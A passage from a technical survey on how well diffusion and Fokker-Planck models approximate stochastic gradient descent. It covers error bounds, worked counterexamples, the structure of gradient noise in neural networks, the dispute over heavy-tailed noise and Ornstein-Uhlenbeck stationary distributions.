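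These theorems assume independent batches, so they do not cover training that uses every example once per epoch. Perko proposes a different continuous model for this case, driven by a random path that repeats every epoch up to a reordering of its increments. There is still no rigorous proof that SGD approaches this model.

### Why long times are a separate problem

The constant C can grow with t. Near a maximum or a saddle point, the loss pushes nearby runs apart, so a small error in one step grows in the following steps. If errors grow like exp(αt), a second-order approximation has a total error of about η²exp(αt)/α. This remains small only up to a training time of order log(1/η), which is the range that Li and Wang give for general losses. (They state an error of order η² there, but their sum gives η^(2−αβ) at t = β log(1/η).)

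Crossing a barrier takes far longer. At a fixed batch size, T is proportional to η, so the Eyring-Kramers time grows like exp(c/η) for some constant c. Halving the learning rate roughly squares the crossing time but extends the guaranteed range only by a fixed amount. The finite-time theorems therefore cannot justify using the Eyring-Kramers formula for SGD. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (2024) makes the general point that results on the diffusion's long-run distribution do not determine the discrete algorithm's long-run behaviour.

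SGD and its diffusion approximation can behave very differently on the double well (w² − 1)²/4. Suppose each step adds +0.38 or −0.38 to the slope with equal probability, and let η = 0.5 and B = 1. The diffusion with this covariance has T = 0.036 and crosses from one well to the other after about 9,000 steps on average. SGD never crosses, because the slope between −1 and the top of the barrier reaches 0.385 at w = −0.58, and the noise can offset at most 0.38 of it. A run that starts at −1 always stays between −1.19 and −0.63. SGD therefore has a separate stationary distribution in each well, while the diffusion has only one.

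McCann (2021), in *Stationary probability distributions of stochastic gradient descent*, found such cases by computing the exact stationary distributions of SGD for one-parameter losses. They arise because a finite dataset produces bounded noise at each point, whereas Brownian motion occasionally makes arbitrarily large moves. Larger batches keep the noise bounded and make its extreme values rarer.

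Even with a single minimum, the stationary distribution of SGD can have a very different shape from the one the diffusion predicts. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Error Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent Algorithms via Diffusion Approximation*, discuss a process equivalent to the coin-toss example after rescaling. At η = 0.25, its stationary distribution is uniform between −1 and 1. The diffusion predicts a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5, which puts about 5 per cent of runs outside this interval, where SGD cannot stay.

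At η = 0.4, each step multiplies w by 0.2 and adds or subtracts 0.8. The runs end up on a fractal set of total length zero, with no points between −0.6 and 0.6. The minimum at w = 0, where the Gaussian density is highest, is in the middle of this gap. The average position is still zero, and McCann proves this for quadratic losses at any learning rate for which the stationary distribution exists.

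Such differences shrink with the learning rate, but how fast depends on how distance is measured. A weak approximation compares averages of smooth functions, which can agree well even if one distribution has a density and the other does not. A weak approximation theorem therefore does not imply convergence in chi-square distance or relative entropy, both of which are infinite if SGD's distribution is singular. McCann measured the largest difference between the densities and found that it shrinks slowly.

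### Approximations that hold for all time

If the loss is strongly convex, with every curvature above some positive constant, it pulls runs together, and an error made a time s ago shrinks like exp(−γs) for some γ > 0. The total error of a second-order approximation therefore stays below a constant times η²/γ instead of growing with t.

Feng and colleagues were the first to use this idea for SGD. They require every minibatch loss to be strongly convex in a ball around the minimum that is large enough that SGD cannot leave it. If every batch gradient at the minimum has length at most b, and every batch loss has curvature at least γ, the radius must exceed 16b/(3γ). Their bound of order η² holds at every step, but it compares SGD with the first two terms of an expansion in η, the value under gradient flow plus a correction proportional to η, rather than with the diffusion itself. These two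 terms depend only on the loss inside the ball, whereas the diffusion can leave the ball, so its averages also depend on the loss outside.

Li and Wang later proved a bound of order η² for an actual diffusion. The average loss has to be strongly convex, but individual batch losses may have several minima as long as they push any run that is far from the origin back inwards. The diffusion uses the refined drift and has no noise outside a large ball. The theorem also applies around a local minimum if SGD never leaves a region where the average loss is strongly convex. It does not cover runs that move from one minimum to another.

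An error of order η² also matters more near stationarity, because the stationary variance is only of order η. In the coin-toss example with η = 0.05, SGD has a stationary variance of η/(1 − η) = 0.0526. The simple diffusion gives 0.0500, and the refined one gives η/(1 + η) = 0.0476. The refined equation describes the mean much better, but its error in the variance is almost twice as large, because its stronger drift narrows the distribution and its noise term has no correction to compensate.

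Walton (2026), in *A Rate Transfer Method*, transfers a convergence bound without requiring the diffusion to stay close to SGD. Choose a nonnegative function V(w) that measures the error, such as the squared distance from the minimum. Suppose calculus shows that its mean under the diffusion satisfies

d(mean V)/dt ≤ −λ·(mean V) + g, with λ > 0.

Walton compares SGD with the diffusion only over short windows of training time and restarts the diffusion from SGD's current position at the beginning of each window. The contraction at rate λ damps the errors from earlier windows. For constant η, the result at every step k is

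mean V(wₖ) ≤ exp(−ληk)·(mean V(w₀)) + (g + Cη)/λ.

The method requires smooth coefficients and bounded moments of the SGD iterates. It recovers the known rates for strongly convex losses, with and without momentum, but does not improve them. For SGD, g is usually of order η too, so the additional error can be as large as the noise floor. The bound shows how fast V falls to a level of order η, but it does not identify the stationary distribution.

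### A bound for isotropic Gaussian noise

For isotropic Gaussian noise, we can bound the distance to the Gibbs distribution directly. The Langevin algorithm adds such noise to ordinary gradient descent:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η∇L(wₖ) + √(2ηT) zₖ,

where the components of zₖ are independent standard Gaussian numbers. If the gradient noise of SGD is itself Gaussian with covariance βI/B, SGD is exactly this algorithm with T = ηβ/(2B). If we instead add the noise on purpose, as Raginsky and colleagues do, any minibatch noise comes on top.

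Vempala and Wibisono proved the following in *Rapid Convergence of the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm* (2019). Suppose the Gibbs distribution satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality with constant C_L, and the slope of the loss changes by at most M times the distance between two points. Let d be the number of parameters and write ρ_L = T·C_L. If η ≤ ρ_L/(4M²), then

KL(k) ≤ exp(−ρ_L ηk)·KL(0) + 8ηdM²/ρ_L.

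The first term shrinks exponentially with training time, while the second is a bias proportional to the learning rate that remains however long the run lasts.

The bias arises because, within each step, the algorithm behaves like a diffusion whose drift stays fixed at −∇L(wₖ) while the position changes. Noise moves the parameters by a squared distance of about 2ηTd, so the squared error in the slope is at most about 2ηTdM². This error adds relative entropy at a rate of order ηdM², while under the log-Sobolev inequality it decays at a rate proportional to ρ_L. The two effects balance at a relative entropy of order ηdM²/ρ_L. Chewi and colleagues later proved convergence under weaker inequalities.

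The bound can be very pessimistic. The quadratic loss with curvatures 1 and 0.01 has ρ_L = 0.01, M = 1 and d = 2, so the bias is at most 1,600η. The bound therefore guarantees a long-run relative entropy below 0.01 only if η is below 0.00000625. By the earlier formula for quadratic losses, the stationary variance in a direction with curvature λ is the Gibbs value multiplied by 1/(1 − ηλ/2). At η = 0.1, this gives a relative entropy of only 0.0007. The exact bias here is proportional to η², not η.

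The theorem does not require convexity, so it also covers losses with several minima, but ρ_L can then be exponentially small. In the double well at T = 0.05, it is about 0.003. If we replace the steep outer walls with parabolas so that M = 2, the theorem requires η < 0.0002. With β = 32, SGD at this learning rate would need a batch size below 0.1 to reach T = 0.05, which is impossible, so we would have to add noise on purpose. Lowering η at a fixed batch size does not help either, because T falls with η and ρ_L shrinks exponentially.

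### A Fokker-Planck equation for discrete steps

Ignashin and colleagues avoid continuous time in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*. Let pₖ be the density of the parameters after k steps. Every run at v moves to v − ηg(v), where g is the batch gradient, so

pₖ₊₁(w) = ∫ pₖ(v) · ⟨δ(w − v + ηg(v))⟩ dv.

The angle brackets denote the average over batches, and the delta function δ places each run at its new position. The equation is exact when the batches are independent.

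To expand it, take a test function f as in the derivation of the continuous equation. After one step, its mean is the integral of ⟨f(w − ηg)⟩ against pₖ. A Taylor expansion gives

⟨f(w − ηg)⟩ = f − η∇f·∇L + (η²/2) ∑ᵢⱼ ⟨gᵢgⱼ⟩ ∂ᵢ∂ⱼf + terms of order η³.

The mean product of two gradient components is their covariance plus the product of their means:

⟨gᵢgⱼ⟩ = Σᵢⱼ/B + ∂ᵢL ∂ⱼL.

Integrating by parts moves the derivatives away from f and leaves the discrete Fokker-Planck equation:

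pₖ₊₁ = pₖ + η∇·(pₖ∇L) + (η²/2) ∑ᵢⱼ ∂ᵢ∂ⱼ[ (Σᵢⱼ/B + ∂ᵢL ∂ⱼL) pₖ ] + terms of order η³.

Multiplying the right-hand side of the continuous equation by η gives the same terms except the one with ∂ᵢL ∂ⱼL. Ignashin and colleagues conclude that the diffusion model keeps the noise term of order η² but omits another term of the same order.

Part of this gap comes from the comparison itself. Following the continuous equation for a full time η changes p by η∂p/∂t plus (η²/2)∂²p/∂t², and the last term already contains most of the apparently missing one. For a single parameter, with primes for derivatives,

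(L′²p)″ = (L′(L′p)′)′ + (L′L″p)′.

To leading order, the first term on the right equals ∂²p/∂t². The second is the actual discrepancy and amounts to an extra drift of −(η/2)L′L″. Li, Tai and E obtained the same correction by adding (η/4)L′² to the loss.

The discrepancy comes only from making time continuous, not from using Brownian noise. A discrete update with Gaussian noise of the same covariance has the same mean and the same ⟨gᵢgⱼ⟩ as SGD, and therefore the same discrete equation up to order η².

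### When the slope and the curvature are both random

Ignashin and colleagues illustrate the effect with a batch loss Gw + ½Hw², where the slope G and the curvature H are drawn independently from Gaussians at every step. G has mean 0 and variance v, and H has mean λ and variance Γ. These are variances of batch averages, so they already include the factor 1/B. The average loss is ½λw², and the gradient noise has variance v + Γw², which grows with the distance from the minimum.

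Each SGD step gives w → (1 − ηH)w − ηG. Once the mean is zero, the variance V of the parameters obeys

Vₖ₊₁ = [ (1 − ηλ)² + η²Γ ] Vₖ + η²v.

It converges if the factor in square brackets is below 1, and the limit is

V = ηv / (2λ − ηλ² − ηΓ).

For the diffusion, dV/dt = −(2λ − ηΓ)V + ηv, so the limit of V is ηv/(2λ − ηΓ). The denominator lacks the ηλ² term that appears in the limit for the discrete update.

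With λ = 1, Γ = 3.2 and η = 0.5, the diffusion predicts a final variance of 1.25v. For SGD, the factor in square brackets is 0.25 + 0.8 = 1.05, so the variance grows by about 5 per cent per step once it is large. If a group of runs starts at the minimum, its variance exceeds the predicted final value after 5 steps and reaches about 650v after 100.

| η | Γ | Final variance, SGD | Final variance, diffusion |
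|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | infinite | 1.25v |
| 0.4 | 3.2 | 1.25v | 0.56v |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.0633v | 0.0595v |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.0526v | 0.0500v |
| 0.01 | 3.2 | 0.00511v | 0.00508v |

Without curvature noise, at η = 0.1, the two variances differ by only about 5 per cent. The breakdown at η = 0.5 requires both a large learning rate and very noisy curvature. In that case, the standard deviation of H is 1.8 times its mean, so the loss curves downwards for 29 per cent of the batches.

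Even in this case, the runs approach a stationary distribution. The geometric mean of |1 − ηH| is about 0.55, so a typical step almost halves the distance between two runs that use the same batches. But the distribution's tails are too heavy for a finite variance. The probability that |w| exceeds a large value x falls roughly like x^(−1.9), and the variance is finite only if the exponent is below −2. The exponent for the diffusion is −2.25, so a moderate change in the tails is enough to make the variance infinite.

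Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*, show that averages can be misleading in such processes. Suppose the curvature is 1 or −1.1 with equal probability, there is no slope noise and η = 1. The average loss then has a maximum at w = 0. Each step multiplies w by 0 or 2.1, so the mean of w grows by 5 per cent per step, but every run eventually lands on the maximum and stays there. They also find learning rates at which SGD leaves a minimum although the continuous-time model does not.

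Ignashin and colleagues suggest adding the squared mean gradient to the noise covariance of the diffusion, which gives the correct final variance in their example. But the modified diffusion still contains noise wherever the gradient is not zero, even when the batch contains the whole dataset and SGD becomes deterministic gradient descent.

They concede that their results do not contradict the diffusion approximation in the limit of infinitesimal steps. Consistent with this, the gap at Γ = 3.2 in the table shrinks to about 0.5 per cent at η = 0.01. The gap was also larger at higher learning rates in their measurements on a small language model.

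A diffusion can also be accurate because the number of parameters is large. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) compares SGD with two diffusions on networks simple enough for a direct comparison. A diffusion matched to the covariance of the gradient noise predicted the loss of SGD less accurately as the learning rate increased. A diffusion derived from the limit of many parameters was more accurate at larger learning rates.

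## What gradient noise looks like in neural networks

The convergence rates for isotropic noise require Σ(w) = βI, with the same β at every point. No network with more parameters than training examples can meet this condition, because the rank of Σ(w) is at most the number of examples. Measurements also show that, near a good fit, the noise is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most.

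### Directions without noise

The deviations of the N single-example gradients from their mean span at most N − 1 directions, so Σ has rank at most N − 1. In a model with d parameters, at least d − N + 1 perpendicular directions receive no noise, which is why Barbieri and colleagues treat degenerate noise as the normal case.

For example, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a network with 11,330 parameters on 1,200 images. At any point, the noise spans at most 1,199 directions, leaving at least 10,131 (89 per cent) without noise. Reducing the batch size B does not raise this limit, because B only rescales the covariance. Weight decay does not raise it either, since it adds the same gradient to every example. Randomly altering the images during training does, because it effectively increases N.

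Along a noise-free direction, the loss on every example has the same slope, so SGD moves exactly as gradient descent does. But these directions change with w, so a direction without noise at one point may have noise at the next.

### Why the noise resembles the Hessian

Suppose a classifier gives label y the probability p(y|x) for input x, and the loss is the cross-entropy, ℓ = −log p(y|x). Differentiating twice gives

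∇²ℓ = ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ − ∇²p/p.

Now average over the examples. The first term on the right becomes a matrix F, known as the empirical Fisher information. The second term vanishes if, for each input, the labels occur as often as the model predicts, because its average is then

∑ p·(∇²p/p) = ∇²(∑ p) = ∇²1 = 0,

where the sums run over the labels. So the Hessian ∇²L equals F. Near a minimum the mean gradient is small, which makes Σ almost equal to F as well, and therefore Σ ≈ ∇²L.

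Suppose a model predicts that a biased coin will land heads with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w)), and 30 per cent of the tosses are heads. At the minimum, the variance of the gradient noise and the curvature of the loss both equal 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

The argument breaks down when a network fits its training data closely. Each training input usually has one fixed label, so for the argument to hold, the model would have to give that label probability 1. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, point out that a standard classifier can do this only with infinite weights.

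Logistic regression shows what happens at finite weights. If the model gives the correct label of example n the probability 1 − εₙ, then

∇ℓₙ = −εₙxₙ and ∇²ℓₙ = εₙ(1 − εₙ)xₙxₙᵀ,

where xₙ is the input, with its sign flipped for one of the two classes. If every εₙ is 0.01, F has the same shape as the Hessian but is only about 1 per cent as large. If the εₙ differ, the shapes differ too, because poorly fitted examples contribute to F in proportion to εₙ² but to the Hessian roughly in proportion to εₙ.

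Another objection, raised by Zhang and colleagues, is that doubling the loss doubles the Hessian but quadruples Σ, so the two cannot be equal in general.

### A power law between noise and curvature

Zhang and colleagues derive a more general relation for a fully connected layer. Replacing one example in a batch with a similar one from the same class slightly changes the layer's input, and a small change in the layer's weights would have the same effect on its output. The example's gradient therefore changes by about its Hessian times that weight change. If these equivalent weight changes are equally large in all directions and independent between examples, Σ is proportional to the average of the squared single-example Hessians, while ∇²L is the average of the Hessians themselves.

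The two matrices should then have similar eigenvectors but different eigenvalues. Let λᵢ be the curvature along the i-th eigenvector of ∇²L and Σᵢᵢ the noise variance in that direction. Zhang and colleagues fit

Σᵢᵢ ∝ λᵢ^γ

and show that γ should lie between 1 and 2 if no single-example loss curves downwards. They tested this on single layers with about 2,500 weights, in small networks for the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. The ranges below cover training sets with 3, 6 and 10 classes.

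| Network and dataset | γ, squared error | γ, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.96–1.07 | 1.14–1.22 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.98–1.03 | 1.31–1.38 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 1.00–1.12 | 1.27–1.51 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 1.00–1.04 | 1.08–1.10 |

With an exponent of γ = 1.5, a direction with 100 times the curvature has 1,000 times the noise variance. The eigenvectors of the noise covariance and the Hessian agreed well but not perfectly. In a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the average correlation between the noise in different Hessian directions was 0.066, compared with about 0.2 after a random rotation. The exponent varies between layers, so a whole network need not follow a single power law.

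For squared error, linear regression gives a simple explanation of γ ≈ 1. Each example's gradient is its residual times its input, and its Hessian depends only on the input. If the size of the residuals is unrelated to the inputs, Σ is the Hessian times the mean squared residual.

*A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* had earlier reported that Σ ≈ ∇²L in a three-layer network on MNIST, with a correlation of up to 0.999 between the entries of the two matrices. The relation held approximately even at random initialisation. This correlation does not prove that γ = 1, because λ and λ^1.14 have a correlation of 0.998 if curvatures are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.0001 and 0.5, about the range in that experiment.

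### Replacing the noise of SGD with isotropic noise

Zhu and colleagues tested in 2018 whether the shape of the noise matters in practice. Starting from a minimum, the diffusion model raises the mean loss at an initial rate of

(η/2B) Tr(∇²L Σ),

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. In the eigenvectors of the Hessian, this trace is the sum of curvature times noise variance. If 140 of the 11,330 directions had equal curvature and the rest had none, noise proportional to the Hessian would raise the loss 81 times as fast as isotropic noise with the same total variance. The real spectrum was also steep, with the 140th eigenvalue only about 1 per cent of the first.

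In one experiment, the training set consisted of 1,000 correctly labelled images of clothing and 200 with random labels. Gradient descent first ran for 3,000 steps and reached a sharp minimum with perfect training accuracy. Training then continued with either SGD or full gradients plus artificial Gaussian noise. SGD left the sharp minimum, and so did artificial noise along the 20 strongest directions of the gradient noise covariance Σ, or even along the single sharpest direction of the loss. Isotropic noise with the same total variance did not leave it, and neither did noise with the correct variance for each parameter but no correlations between parameters, so a diagonal Σ was not an adequate substitute for the full matrix.

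The noise also varied across parameter space. During the SGD run, Tr(∇²L Σ) fell by a factor of about ten million, so the noise, the curvature or both changed greatly as the parameters moved.

### Smaller fluctuations in flatter directions

Under isotropic noise, parameters should fluctuate most in flat directions, because the stationary variance is T/λ. Feng and Tu (2020), in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, found the opposite. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units on MNIST, with η = 0.1 and B = 50, and tracked the 2,500 weights between these layers for ten epochs late in training. They used principal component analysis to split the motion into perpendicular directions, ordered by variance. The weights drifted steadily in the first direction and moved randomly in the others. Excluding the first direction, the leading 35 or so contained about 90 per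 cent of the variance.

For each direction, Feng and Tu defined the flatness Fᵢ as the width of the region in which the loss stays below e times its minimum L₀. At a distance x from the minimum, the loss was close to L₀ exp(4x²/Fᵢ²), so the curvature there is 8L₀/Fᵢ² at x = 0. Under the Gibbs distribution, the variance of the weights along each direction would be proportional to Fᵢ², so doubling the width would quadruple the variance. They measured a variance roughly proportional to Fᵢ⁻⁴, which means that doubling the width reduced the variance about sixteenfold.

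Noise that grows with curvature explains part of this. If the noise is uncorrelated across the Hessian's eigenvectors, the stationary variance is ηΣᵢᵢ/(2Bλᵢ), which scales as λᵢ^(γ−1). For γ between 1 and 2, the exponent of Fᵢ is between 0 and −2, far from −4.

*Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* attributes the inverse relation to runs that are not yet stationary. In a flat direction the pull towards the minimum is weak, so for a long time the variance is just the accumulated noise, ηΣᵢᵢt/B, which is proportional to λᵢ^γ, or Fᵢ^(−2γ). Feng and Tu also neglected the pull in their explanation, because it acts slowly when the loss is small, and obtained an exponent of −2. With γ = 1.14, which Zhang and colleagues measured for the same type of network, the exponent −2γ would be about −2.3. The direction of the effect is therefore clear, but its size is still uncertain.

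The sampling method may affect the noise. If each example appears once per epoch, the noise nearly cancels over an epoch in directions where the parameters change slowly. On an MNIST network with 386 parameters, Ignashin and colleagues found that this kind of sampling strongly reduced the variance between runs.

A published reply, *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), constructs a different energy function for which a Boltzmann distribution (physicists' name for a Gibbs distribution) holds. But any positive density p has this form if we define the energy as −T log p, and the loss itself still does not determine the distribution.

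### Transformers and language models

The early measurements all used small image classifiers. For a model with 124 million parameters, the covariance matrix Σ has about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries and would fill about 60 petabytes at four bytes per entry. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) calls the full covariance computationally prohibitive to model and notes that theorists often replace it with a single number or a diagonal matrix.

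One way around this is to measure the noise in only a few directions. Ignashin and colleagues trained a 6.6-million-parameter transformer on Wikipedia text, used full-gradient steps to bring it closer to a critical point, and found the 20 sharpest directions. They estimated the noise in these directions from 500 batches of 32 examples. A fit with noise variance proportional to curvature had a coefficient of variation of 0.23.

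This is only weak evidence of proportionality. The 20 curvatures all lie between 46.5 and 55.8, so proportional noise would differ by at most 20 per cent across the 20 directions. Noise of equal strength in every direction might fit about as well.

Two other studies from 2026 cover larger language models but measure something other than Σ. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (2026) examines the changes between checkpoints 200 steps apart in a transformer with a reported 51 million parameters. Ten isotropic random vectors in so many dimensions would have nearly equal lengths and be almost perpendicular, so a principal component analysis would find ten nearly equal variances. The observed relative spread was 229 to 576 times larger than isotropic noise would give. However, training used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step, and the changes include systematic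 movement as well as noise. Changes that shrink or grow over time would also produce unequal variances, even if each were isotropic.

*Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping* (2026) records minibatch gradients of a 124-million-parameter language model at four points from the start to almost the end of training. In every recorded weight matrix, a few singular values were much larger than the rest, so most of the gradient lay in a few directions. These gradients include the mean gradient as well as the noise. The results make isotropic noise look implausible for language models, but they don't show how the noise varies over a wide range of curvature.

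### The dispute over heavy tails

In 2019, Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban argued in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* that gradient noise has heavy tails rather than Gaussian ones, with the probability of a value larger than x falling only like x^(−α) for α below 2. The variance is then infinite, so the usual central limit theorem fails and averages of many such values approach an α-stable distribution instead of a Gaussian.

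Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counted as a sample. According to *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, Şimşekli and colleagues pooled the values for all parameters and treated them as draws from one distribution, which assumes isotropic noise. Gaussian noise whose strength varies across parameters can look heavy-tailed when pooled. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1 in 99 per cent of parameters and 10 in the rest. The pooled kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are, is about 77, compared with 3 for a Gaussian.

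Across minibatches, however, the noise in the same paper looked close to Gaussian for batches larger than 16. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, applied formal statistical tests and similarly found that gradients usually had power-law tails across parameters, but minibatch noise usually did not. They did find a power law in the eigenvalues of the gradient covariance, which is a form of anisotropy.

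In *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2021) proved that gradient noise has finite variance if the data have finite fourth moments and the activation functions have bounded slopes. They tracked the variance forwards through the layers and then backwards through the derivatives. For a fixed training set of N examples, no such proof is needed, because N finite gradients always have a finite variance.

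Even if the gradient noise has finite variance, it is close to Gaussian only when batches are large enough. By the Berry-Esseen theorem, which Wu and colleagues use, the error of the Gaussian approximation in one direction is at most a constant times √(kurtosis/B), where B is the batch size and the kurtosis is that of a single example's gradient in that direction. The kurtosis can be large for rare features. If only one example in 1,000 has a nonzero gradient in some direction, always of the same size, the kurtosis is about 1,000. With B = 32, about 97 per cent of batches then contain no such example, so the noise is far from Gaussian.

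As in the earlier example with random slope and curvature, the parameters can also have heavy tails when the gradient noise does not. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) studies linear regression with Gaussian data, one parameter, η = ½ and B = 1:

wₖ₊₁ = (1 − ½Xₖ²)wₖ − ½XₖYₖ,

where Xₖ and Yₖ are independent standard Gaussians. At any fixed w, all moments of the gradient are finite. But a large Xₖ multiplies the current error, and a few large values in a row can produce a huge one. The stationary distribution has a power-law tail with exponent of about 2.9. Even with ten million steps, a statistical test could not rule out a log-normal tail, so tail measurements on real networks need caution.

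### The equation for heavy-tailed noise

An α-stable model replaces Brownian motion with a process that jumps. To see the effect on the Fokker-Planck equation, split the density into waves with wave vectors k. Ordinary diffusion damps each wave at rate T|k|², while isotropic α-stable noise damps it at rate c|k|^α. The equation becomes

∂p/∂t = ∇·(p∇L) − c(−Δ)^(α/2) p.

The fractional Laplacian (−Δ)^(α/2) multiplies a wave with wavevector k by |k|^α. Its coefficient is c = (η/B)^(α−1) s^α, where s is the scale of the noise from one example, so the learning rate η and batch size B still enter only through their ratio. At α = 2, the equation reduces to the ordinary Fokker-Planck equation with T = c.

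For α below 2, the new term depends on the density everywhere, because a run can arrive from far away in a single jump. On a flat loss, the width of the distribution grows like t^(1/α) instead of √t. On a quadratic loss, the stationary distribution has infinite variance, so the mean loss is infinite at every learning rate. For a fixed training set, the model can therefore describe at most a limited range of noise sizes, and it cannot describe the most extreme values.

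### When isotropic noise is a reasonable model

Isotropy is a good assumption if we deliberately add enough isotropic Gaussian noise. Each step of the Langevin algorithm adds variance 2ηT in every direction, where T is now the chosen temperature. Minibatch sampling adds a further η²Σᵢᵢ/B in direction i, so the ratio of unwanted to intended variance is ηΣᵢᵢ/(2BT). With T = 0.01, B = 32 and Σᵢᵢ = 6.4 in the noisiest direction, this ratio is 1 at η = 0.1 and 0.01 at η = 0.001.

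Noise can also be isotropic within a group of similar directions. The 20 sharp directions in the 6.6-million-parameter transformer have nearly the same curvature, and the measurements are compatible with nearly equal noise. We can then assign these directions a common temperature and use the quadratic theory to describe fluctuations along them, provided that movement in the other directions barely affects the slope or noise along the sharp ones. That temperature does not apply to flatter directions, so we cannot use it to predict how long a run takes to leave the minimum through one of them.

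## Noise that differs by direction but not by position

Real gradient noise is anisotropic and changes with w. If it is anisotropic but constant, and the loss is quadratic, we can still solve the Fokker-Planck equation exactly. Let L(w) = ½wᵀHw, where every eigenvalue of the Hessian H is positive, and let the diffusion matrix D be any constant covariance matrix. Mandt and colleagues used this model, an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, to describe SGD near a minimum. The shape of the noise affects the stationary distribution but not the exponential rate at which SGD approaches it.

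### The Lyapunov equation

The process is dW = −HW dt + √(2D) dBₜ. Over a short time dt, the drift multiplies the position by I − H dt, and the noise adds an independent amount with covariance 2D dt. The covariance V of the runs therefore becomes (I − H dt)V(I − H dt) + 2D dt, which to first order gives

dV/dt = −HV − VH + 2D.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the Lyapunov equation for the stationary covariance S:

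HS + SH = 2D.

In coordinates along the eigenvectors of H, with curvatures λᵢ, each entry can be read off separately:

Sᵢⱼ = 2Dᵢⱼ/(λᵢ + λⱼ).

If the weights start with a Gaussian distribution, their distribution stays Gaussian throughout training, so the stationary density is proportional to exp(−½wᵀS⁻¹w) whenever S is invertible. Arnold and Erb (2014) prove in *Sharp entropy decay for hypocoercive and non-symmetric Fokker-Planck equations with linear drift* that this is the only stationary density in that case.

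Isotropic noise, D = T·I, gives variance T/λ in a direction with curvature λ. If the noise is proportional to the curvature, D = cH, then the stationary covariance is S = cI, and the runs spread equally far in flat and steep directions. The stationary distribution is the Gibbs distribution of L only if S = T·H⁻¹, which by the Lyapunov equation requires D = T·I. Anisotropic noise therefore never gives the Gibbs distribution of L in this model.

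The mean loss is less sensitive. Taking the trace of the Lyapunov equation gives Tr(HS) = Tr(D), so the final mean loss is

½Tr(HS) = ½Tr(D).

It depends only on the total strength of the noise, however the noise is divided between steep and flat directions.

### When the probability current vanishes

For the Gaussian density p with covariance S, the gradient is ∇p = −pS⁻¹w. Inserting this into the probability current gives

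J = −pHw − D∇p = p(DS⁻¹ − H)w.

Detailed balance requires J = 0 everywhere, and therefore HS = D. Since D is symmetric, HS = SH, so H also commutes with D = HS. Conversely, if H and D commute, S = H⁻¹D solves the Lyapunov equation and satisfies HS = D. Detailed balance therefore holds exactly when HD = DH, meaning the noise and curvature matrices share a set of perpendicular eigenvectors.

Noise proportional to the Hessian meets this condition, so it produces no stationary current even though the final distribution is not the Gibbs distribution of L. Metafune, Pallara and Priola (2002), in *Spectrum of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck operators in Lp spaces with respect to invariant measures*, mention an equivalent condition for the equation's operator to be self-adjoint. When the operator is self-adjoint, the solution is a sum of orthogonal modes that decay independently. Otherwise the modes overlap,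 which affects early convergence.

### A rotating current

Let H = (1 0; 0 2) and D = T(1 0.5; 0.5 1). The noise has the same strength in each parameter, but the two components are positively correlated. It is three times as strong (in variance) along the diagonal w₁ = w₂ as in the perpendicular direction. The curvature, however, has its eigenvectors along the axes, so H and D do not commute. The entry formula gives

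S = T(1 1/3; 1/3 1/2).

The variances, T and T/2, and the mean loss, T, are the same as for isotropic noise at temperature T, and the only difference is that the parameters are now correlated.

The inverse of S is (1/T)(9/7 −6/7; −6/7 18/7), and the current works out as

J = p · ( (−w₁ + 3w₂)/7, (−3w₁ + 2w₂)/14 ).

At the point (1, 0), the probability current points to the lower left, and at (0, 1) it points to the right and slightly upwards. Probability therefore circulates clockwise around the minimum, along ellipses of constant density. Since it never crosses from one ellipse to another, the density does not change over time.

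The rotation arises because runs leave the minimum and return to it by different routes. The noise tends to push them out along the diagonal, say to (a, a). The slope alone would then bring them back along (a·exp(−t), a·exp(−2t)). The second parameter returns faster, so the path bends towards the w₁ axis. Averaged over many excursions, the motion is clockwise in both the upper right and the lower left.

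A point carried by the average flow would take 2π√14, or about 23.5, time units to complete one revolution, which is 235 steps at η = 0.1. A run's position loses most of its correlation with earlier positions in about 10 steps, so a plot of a single run would look like random jitter. The rotation appears only in averages. The line from the minimum to the run's current position sweeps out an average area of T/6 per unit of training time, whereas under detailed balance the clockwise and anticlockwise areas would cancel on average.

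### The exponential rate depends only on the curvature

If the runs start with mean a and covariance V(0), then at time t they have

mean exp(−Ht)a and covariance S + exp(−Ht)(V(0) − S)exp(−Ht).

D affects S but does not appear in any exponential. The slowest part of the mean decays like exp(−λ_min t), where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of H.

This also holds for non-Gaussian starts, as polynomial test functions show. In the earlier equation for the average of a test function f, the drift term is now −(Hw)·∇f, and the diffusion term contains the second derivatives of f. If f is a polynomial, the drift term keeps its degree and the diffusion term lowers it by two, so the highest-degree part obeys an equation without D. In the example, the term w₁ⁿw₂ᵐ decays at the rate n + 2m. Metafune and colleagues prove that these polynomials account for all the modes when the starting density has,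 for instance, a finite chi-square distance from the stationary one. The decay rates are all the sums of the λᵢ, with repetitions allowed, and the spectral gap is λ_min.

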